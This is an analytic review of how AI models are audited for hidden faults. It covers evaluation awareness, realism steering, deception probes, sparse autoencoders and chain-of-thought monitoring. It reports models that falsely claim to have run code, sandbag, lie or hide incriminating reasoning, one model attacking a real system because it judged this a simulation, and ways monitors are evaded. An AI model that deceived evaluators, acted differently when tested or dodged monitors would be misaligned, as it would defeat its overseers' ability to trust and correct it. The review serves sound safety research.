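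Another approach is to use faults that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a freely available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. Their own test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, but another group's large-scale automated search found prompts that did. Kane and colleagues then briefly trained the model on examples of the behaviour, letting only a small part of its adjustable numbers change. They reasoned that a model picks up a behaviour faster if it already has it. With 5% of the numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

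That result is promising and comes from a real fault. However, the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before training the model on examples of it. Kane and colleagues also say they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The control cases are themselves clean results, because the evidence that the model has no tendency towards the other two behaviours is that a large search didn't find any.

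Real incidents also provide natural test cases. Anthropic has published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a system on the real internet while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. The model still attacked when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. Other auditors can use the transcript to check whether their own scenarios would have elicited this behaviour.

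Collections of natural faults contain only faults that somebody has found, and this bias is hard to remove. People worry most about the faults nobody has found yet, which are probably harder to detect. A detection rate measured on known natural faults is therefore likely to be too optimistic, even if those faults are perfectly realistic.

Developers could reduce this bias by comparing two ways of finding faults. Suppose staff use an early version of a model for a month while auditors test the same version, and neither group sees the other's findings. If ordinary use turns up 20 serious faults and the audit found eight of them, the audit's detection rate for faults of that kind is about 40%. Both groups have to examine the same version because, if the developer fixed the audit's findings first, staff would find only the faults the audit missed. The estimate would still be too high if staff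 and auditors tend to overlook the same things.

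## Do test results hold in real use?

Test results can fail to carry over to real use because the real task differs from the tested one, or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. A model is also used far more often than it is tested, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen thousands of times. Staff who use a model for a month can find faults that an audit missed, because they see how it behaves outside a test.

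### From written biology to the laboratory

Language models beat experts on many written biology tests, and they can help beginners do better on biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems with help from several leading mid-2025 models. They were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), and they outperformed experts on several of the benchmarks.

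Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models of the same generation helped novices in a real laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced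 them.

Hong and colleagues chose their main outcome in advance, which was completion of the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without access (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

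The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, though no benefit is still possible and a threefold benefit looks unlikely. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

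Models of about the same age quadrupled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks and improved novices' laboratory work by about 40%. The two figures measure different things in different people, but they are too far apart for the first to serve as an estimate of the second. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. In the cloning task, for example, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it's easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. Specialists and experienced forecasters didn't predict the laboratory results well either. They expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

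The trial has problems of external validity too. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But participants weren't allowed to study at home and got only four hours of training in using the models, whereas a determined attacker could prepare for months. The most important limitation is that the models date from mid-2025, and developers are now releasing models several generations newer. A developer that cites the trial as evidence that its latest model gives novices little help is overclaiming, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still good evidence that high scores on written tests don't establish how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

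The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws an even less justified conclusion from a much weaker result. Reflection, which develops Beam, gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus using either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that without laboratory work the trial can't capture hands-on skill or show whether the plans would succeed. It then says that, given the small sample and a significant outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". But a small sample with an outlier is a reason not to draw any conclusion, and a comparison between two models can't show how much either one adds to what people could do without it.

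### Models that recognise a test

Fortune (2025) reported that when evaluators tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model replied "I think you're testing me" and asked for honesty about what was happening. The evaluators admitted that the test was somewhat clumsy, but models also recognise better-designed tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

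The figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. All the models tended to find transcripts written by Claude more natural, so the results change with the share of Claude conversations among the real examples. Asking every model the same questions can also understate some models' ability by up to 0.08, a large error given that the best and worst models are only 0.13 apart. Li and colleagues correct for both problems, but they can't rule out that a model pretends not to recognise a test.

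Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a much starker contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where they had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

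A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not act on it. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% between how readily they complied when they believed they were being observed and when they didn't. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much like those that didn't. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could make it take more covert actions. OpenAI has said that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the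 model mentioned being tested too often.

These findings are compatible because the effect can vary between models and behaviours, so a developer can't dismiss the problem by citing a study of other models. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may reason that breaking rules in a simulation does no harm. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned this way when it attacked a real system.

### Who seems to be asking

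A model may also respond to clues about who is using it. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested this with Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

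On average, Claude behaved only slightly differently when the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do in an ethical dilemma, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would follow through fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 percentage points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious.

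The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Zhong and colleagues don't think the changes they found are obviously harmful, and several of the changes concern what a model says about itself rather than what it does. But many alignment tests use made-up people and companies, so they would miss a model that behaves differently towards real, important ones. Evaluators who test a model while logged in under their own names might also see behaviour that customers don't.

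The models' visible reasoning rarely mentioned any of this. In the main experiment, it referred to being tested in 1.5% of trials and to the user's identity in 0.84%. In the comparison across companies, 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces mentioned recognising the user, compared with under 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models, which still changed their behaviour. A system card's report that a new model mentions tests less often than its predecessor is therefore weak evidence that it recognises fewer of them.

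### Making tests more realistic

One response is to build tests that a model can't distinguish from real work. The UK AI Security Institute tried this by extending Petri, which simulates users and tools much as Anthropic's automated audit does. Petri's simulations can contain suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake files. The team studied how Claude Code communicates with the model and copied Claude Code's tools and instructions, so that the model being tested appeared to be working as a research assistant inside Anthropic (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

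In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI checked how realistic its simulation was by rerunning tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code. It then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still tell it from ordinary work. The paper concludes that the simulation mostly solved the problem of unrealistic surroundings, but that models can still recognise a test from the task.

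That may be unavoidable, because these tests cover high-stakes situations that models rarely encounter. Souly and colleagues argue that it does no damage if the same tasks also occur in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there. That's fair, but only if the real situation looks as much like a test as the simulated one does. A model that noticed it had real access to something important might stop suspecting a test when its behavior matters most.

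The institute found no sabotage in any of the four models it tested. It calls this result initial evidence, partly because a model might only sabotage research when it was very confident of not being caught. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Such rates depend on how evaluators count. If Petri rewinds a conversation because the target became suspicious, the final version may show no suspicion even though an earlier attempt did. Souly and colleagues therefore give separate rates for the last attempt, any attempt and the average, and other evaluators should say which they use.

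In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist and colleagues (2026) automate the search for realism. Before each move, the simulator drafts several versions and prompts a copy of the target model for ways to make them look more like real use. The researchers instruct the simulator to keep whatever the scenario is meant to probe, so that it doesn't make the test realistic by making it harmless. The approach makes sense, but it relies on the target model to report truthfully what looks fake. A model could deliberately leave out its best clues so that it can still recognise tests.

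### Suppressing the signal

Developers can also try to stop a model from recognising a test, even one that looks fake, using a technique called realism steering. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it has picked up. Researchers can compare these numbers for text that looks like a test and text that doesn't, and extract a pattern that seems to represent "this is a test". They then suppress that pattern during the evaluation. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

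Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*. Suppressing the signal modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. It had limited effects on others, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

The second result is reassuring only if steering removes the model's awareness. If it doesn't, a model that hides its deceptive tendencies during tests would keep hiding them, and the developer would also see no change. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose such a model. It cites work by Hua and colleagues as some support for the method, but nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also didn't use steering in its most realistic sessions, where the model had real tools on isolated computers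 and sometimes copies of the company's code.

The increase in misuse is ambiguous too, because interfering with a model's internal numbers could weaken its refusals for reasons unrelated to tests. Developers could check this by suppressing random patterns of the same strength. They could also try steering on model organisms trained to behave well only when they recognise a test, and report how many of them the steering exposes.

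### Evidence from real internal use

Anthropic's primary answer to evaluation awareness is to have its staff use a new model for real work and monitor what it does. It calls this evidence "inherently immune" to the problem because there is no test to recognise. Anthropic thinks this evidence, together with steering, makes it unlikely that evaluation awareness undermines its conclusions.

This is a strong reply because real work can't be unrealistic. Before the release of Mythos Preview, testing and early internal use revealed that the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. But Anthropic also says that data from real use may be less varied and less adversarial than deliberate tests, so it may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. For those situations, the company falls back on audits and steering, where the evidence about awareness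 is weakest.

Anthropic's employees also aren't typical users, and Transluce's study suggests that models can detect this. Even invented people with jobs at AI organisations shifted Claude's behaviour in the same direction as famous people did, though by less. Internal use may therefore be free of evaluation awareness but still show how the model treats people who work at AI companies rather than typical users.

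Someone also has to notice the misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitoring is largely automatic, and researchers read around 50 of the most worrying transcripts a week. The METR staff member's best strategy for getting past one of the monitors almost always succeeded. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to find such weaknesses without being told about them. That is plausible, but it will need checking again for more capable models. Any harm a model does during internal use is real, so developers can't safely use this method to look for the worst behaviour.

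### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

Even a perfectly realistic test that the model doesn't recognise can miss a rare fault. The limit of about 0.13% for an audit of 2,300 clean sessions came from the rule of three, a standard result in statistics that gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

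(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. After 100,000 such trials, the bound is 0.003%, or 300 failures. A developer would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses.

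The bound is an upper limit on how often the model fails, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. But a developer that wants to claim a rate below 3/n needs other evidence.

The formula also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If their AI judge catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 0.6% after 1,000 trials with no detected failures.

Most importantly, the trials have to be drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations switch between languages, and a model fails in one in ten of those. It then fails in 0.1% of all conversations, or 10,000 times in ten million. If every test conversation is in a single language, the test will miss all of these failures. A million trials without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate, but that bound would apply only to single-language conversations.

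Invented test cases tend to be too uniform. UK AISI studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. Tests that search for failures include too many cases where the model is likely to fail. Anthropic advises caution with the failure rates from one such search, because it targeted interesting failures and used scenarios tailored to particular models. A 20% failure rate in scenarios like these doesn't mean that the model fails in 20% of real conversations.

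A representative sample contains very few examples of anything rare. If 1% of real conversations involve switching languages, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten. Even if all ten are clean, the failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 26%. Evaluators can instead deliberately test 1,000 conversations that switch languages. If all are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for that type is 0.3%. Because the type makes up only 1% of use, it can then add at most 0.003 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Establishing a limit that low by random sampling would take about 100,000 conversations. But evaluators have to know which rare situations to look for and how common they are.

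### Do pre-release results predict what happens after release?

The most direct way to check whether test results hold in real use is to predict how often a model will misbehave, release it, and count how often it does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have done the best study of this kind so far. They took users' real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, deleted the last reply, and had the new model write it instead. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release.

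The researchers compared this method with a conventional test reported in OpenAI's system cards, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The conventional test was right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance. These percentages are based on a few dozen cases at most, so they could easily have been different. Still, an improved score on the conventional test gave readers little basis for concluding that users would see less of the content. Difficult prompts may still be useful for a different purpose, finding out how a model copes under pressure.

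The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but on their planned measure it didn't. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, about as many as expected by chance. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simpler forecast. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where a rate had changed by at least half, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

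The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied that software perfectly. This suggests engineers can fix much of the problem, though they would have to confirm this on a future release.

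The study also uses the same AI grader for the prediction and the outcome. If the grader can't detect a subtle kind of deception, it will miss that deception both before and after release, and the two counts will still agree. The results therefore show that OpenAI can often predict what its grader will flag, but showing that the grader is accurate requires separate evidence.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with using tools or doing longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that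 the model hadn't finished. This is a serious limitation because developers increasingly sell models as agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 11 models from several companies by how often they misbehaved in WildChat conversations. The order nearly matched the one from Petri's audits (a correlation of 0.97), even though Petri tests for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, and most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Models that behave well in everyday chats could also behave well when the stakes are high. It could also be that common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall score, which would make a good score weaker evidence that a model avoids the dangerous behaviour the audit is meant to find. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Developers could partly test this by checking whether the rankings still agree when they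 count only Petri's most serious findings.

All of these comparisons concern misbehaviour common enough to measure. Williams and colleagues say their method is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one.

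## Are methods that read a model's reasoning or internal states ready?

A behavioural test can catch a fault only if the model shows it during the test. Other methods search the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or the numbers it computes along the way, for signs of a fault. Developers already cite both kinds of evidence when they release models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of the model's written reasoning among its protections, and Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview relied partly on realism steering. These methods could in principle expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but researchers have mostly tried them on lies that they instructed or trained a model to tell.

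### How a deception probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property from that list. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the best-known deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It works as follows:

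1. Researchers pair short factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and have the model process them.
2. They cut off the last five words of each statement and record one layer's activations for the last five tokens that remain.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high after an instruction to deceive and low after an instruction to be honest.
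4. To score a new reply, they average the weighted sum over all its tokens, leaving out any written reasoning.
5. They set a threshold that only 1% of ordinary, harmless replies exceed, and count how many known lies exceed it.

For a reply of *T* tokens, the score is

(1/T) × Σ (w · xₜ + b)

where *xₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

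The correction matters most when the probe raises no alarm, because it now misses 27 lies in 100 instead of 4. Alarms need checking at either miss rate. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, only about 7% of the corrected probe's alarms would flag actual lies.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Cooney and colleagues next told 31 freely available models to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies a detector correctly clears. The probe's median was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging.

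But the models people worry about would lie without being told to. To get closer to this, the researchers trained 13 model organisms to hide something. One acts as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. For example, it uses feminine forms for the user when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French.

On these models, the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill's probe fell to 0.52. A classifier based on how a model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions fell to 0.50. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", stayed above chance at 0.65. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning did best, at 0.82. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

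Part of the problem is the threshold, which was set using ordinary chats and was wrong for these models. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually scored a lie higher than an honest answer. Someone with a collection of each model's known lies could adjust the threshold, but a developer checking a new model for unknown lies doesn't have such a collection.

Other groups have found the same weakness. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested both of the older detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models were instructed or trained to tell, and found near-chance accuracy in many settings. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained the language model itself to say whether it had lied, using about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, such as flattering a user or pretending to be bad at chess. The AUROC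 rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging.

Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned the surface features of each kind of lie. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 when asked whether there was a lie. Asking a large model may work better than training a specialised detector, although some of the scenarios included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes the lie easy to detect if the instruction is visible.

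### When is a false statement a lie?

All these figures depend on researchers knowing which examples are lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers usually don't know this. They focus on strategic deception, where a model deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something, and give three reasons why apparent examples may be something else.

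Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so without representing what Alice will believe.

A false answer may also be fiction. In one test from MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays an agent who guards a secret facility under the White House and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer but added stage directions, such as snapping to attention, so it was probably writing a scene rather than trying to fool anyone.

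Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false answer was honest.

A model organism trained to make a false statement may not be lying, because it may have learned to produce the statement without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, including AuditBench, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. This makes AuditBench a poor test of lie detectors, though it can still be used to measure whether auditors find a planted behaviour. Many of the organisms are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which falsely confessed to four of AuditBench's hidden traits in 17.5–20% of answers before any such training.

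To test a lie detector, researchers need cases in which they can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Showing this requires some way to detect lies, so they can only build test cases in which some method already works, and those cases are probably easier than the ones that matter.

Even the factual part of the labels can be wrong. In one Liars' Bench setting, models give wrong answers to WMDP questions under pressure. An AI checker disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.77. The checker makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similar error rate in WMDP itself, whose answer key may be wrong for nearly a third of its questions. Errors at that rate would also make WMDP less reliable as a measure of dangerous knowledge.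 Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second review.

So poor results on these benchmarks may partly reflect poor labels, and good results may come from detecting something other than lies. Both possibilities make it harder for a developer to judge whether it can rely on a probe.

### What sparse autoencoders add

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could in principle reveal a fault that nobody suspected. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations *x* as a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from that list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

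‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations *x̂*. The second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in *f*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. People or another AI model label each feature from the texts that activate it. An auditor can then read which concepts are active when the model answers a question.

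Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked in March 2025 whether the features were useful for a practical task, recognising harmful requests. They trained detectors on requests disguised with some jailbreaks and tested the detectors on requests disguised with others.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have used to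 tell them apart. The team decided to give this research lower priority.

Marks, who worked on the first blind auditing game, objects that the experiment tests the wrong thing. He argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that work better on new jailbreaks, and that there was little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. Nanda, who worked on both DeepMind papers, replied that he based his view on several failed attempts at useful tasks, and that a good use should be easier to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped. Marks is right that one task can't settle what the features represent. But a developer that cites them as evidence of safety needs to show that they work for that purpose, and the evidence for that is weak so far.

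Later results for sparse autoencoders haven't been much better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) found that adding them to a set of simple methods didn't consistently improve results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, versions with partly random components had features that seemed just as interpretable. Low reconstruction error and sensible labels are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

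An autoencoder can still suggest what to investigate, as it did for a few faults in AuditBench, but the absence of an alarming feature is very weak evidence that the model has no fault.

The linear probe's success in DeepMind's experiment also helps explain the failures with deception. The researchers had reliable labels because people can read a request and largely agree on whether it is harmful. The same type of probe may therefore be close to ready for flagging harmful requests but far from ready for certifying honesty.

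### When written reasoning counts as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs of bad intentions. However, the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does.

One way to measure faithfulness is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. Another way is to add a hint and see whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Hopkins and colleagues taught models that the answer with a star next to it was correct, then put the star next to a wrong answer. The models often chose it and justified the choice with facts about the subject. In one model family, the share of answers labelled as lies in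 this setting rose from 51% to 78% as the models grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Those models wrote their explanations after answering, so the figures may overstate the problem for reasoning written before the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although that work tested only one kind of hint. Hopkins and colleagues also think the models may not know that the star influenced them. In that case they aren't hiding anything, but a monitor that reads the explanation still won't detect the star's influence.

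*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a monitor doesn't need a model's reasoning to be completely faithful. The reasoning only needs to be monitorable, meaning that the text reveals enough to catch the dangerous behaviour. For example, a monitor can catch a model planning to sabotage a program even if the model describes its arithmetic inaccurately. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states the requirement more exactly: whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part has to appear in a form the monitor can read.

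A developer that relies on a clean chain of thought therefore has to support several claims. The harmful task must be too hard for the model to do without written reasoning. The model must write that reasoning in readable language rather than a private code. The text must include the part that reveals the plan, and the monitor must recognise it. If any of these claims is false, the chain of thought can look clean even when the model is carrying out a harmful plan. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a similar chain of five conditions and asks developers to disclose an indicator for each. Outsiders could then see where the argument is weakest.

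### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests that other groups now use. A monitor sees the chain of thought and some information about the task, but not the final answer, and has to predict something about the model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes several of the tests. In one, the model answers graduate-level science questions with and without a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, instructions give the model a reason to deliberately answer WMDP questions wrongly.

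*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0. One that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case gets 0.81. As with an AI judge, developers should publish both rates, because a score of 0.45 could mean either many false alarms or many missed cases.

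The monitor can detect a hint's influence only if the hint affects the model's behaviour. In the tests described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, the evaluators sample 30 replies with the hint and 30 without, and use some of them to choose questions where the hint has an effect. They calculate the score from the remaining replies, because reusing the first ones would favour questions where the hint only seemed to matter by chance.

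This is careful work, and it measures the property that monitoring depends on more directly than most safety tests do. But the researchers chose the influences themselves, so the tests show whether a monitor can spot a known hint. A hidden aim that arose by accident may leave fewer traces. There is also no agreed pass mark. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several organisations, said it was unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given field.

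That statement, from July 2025, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". It recommended research into whether training could make the text less revealing, whether models would write differently if they knew about the monitor, and whether new designs would move the reasoning out of the text altogether. It said questions like these needed answers before anyone could have confidence in the method as a safety measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues were among the co-authors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

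### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

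OpenAI points out that its concerns about monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. The first point is only partly reassuring, because the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that monitorability also fell in the standard tests.

The second point needs care because a less revealing chain of thought can make a model look better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If both models misbehaved equally often but the grader caught 80% of cases with Sol and 40% with Astra, Astra would still receive half as many flags. Astra may well be better aligned, but OpenAI would have to check its grader on both models to show this from the flags.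 Comparing actions that anyone can verify without the chain of thought, such as deleting files, would be fairer.

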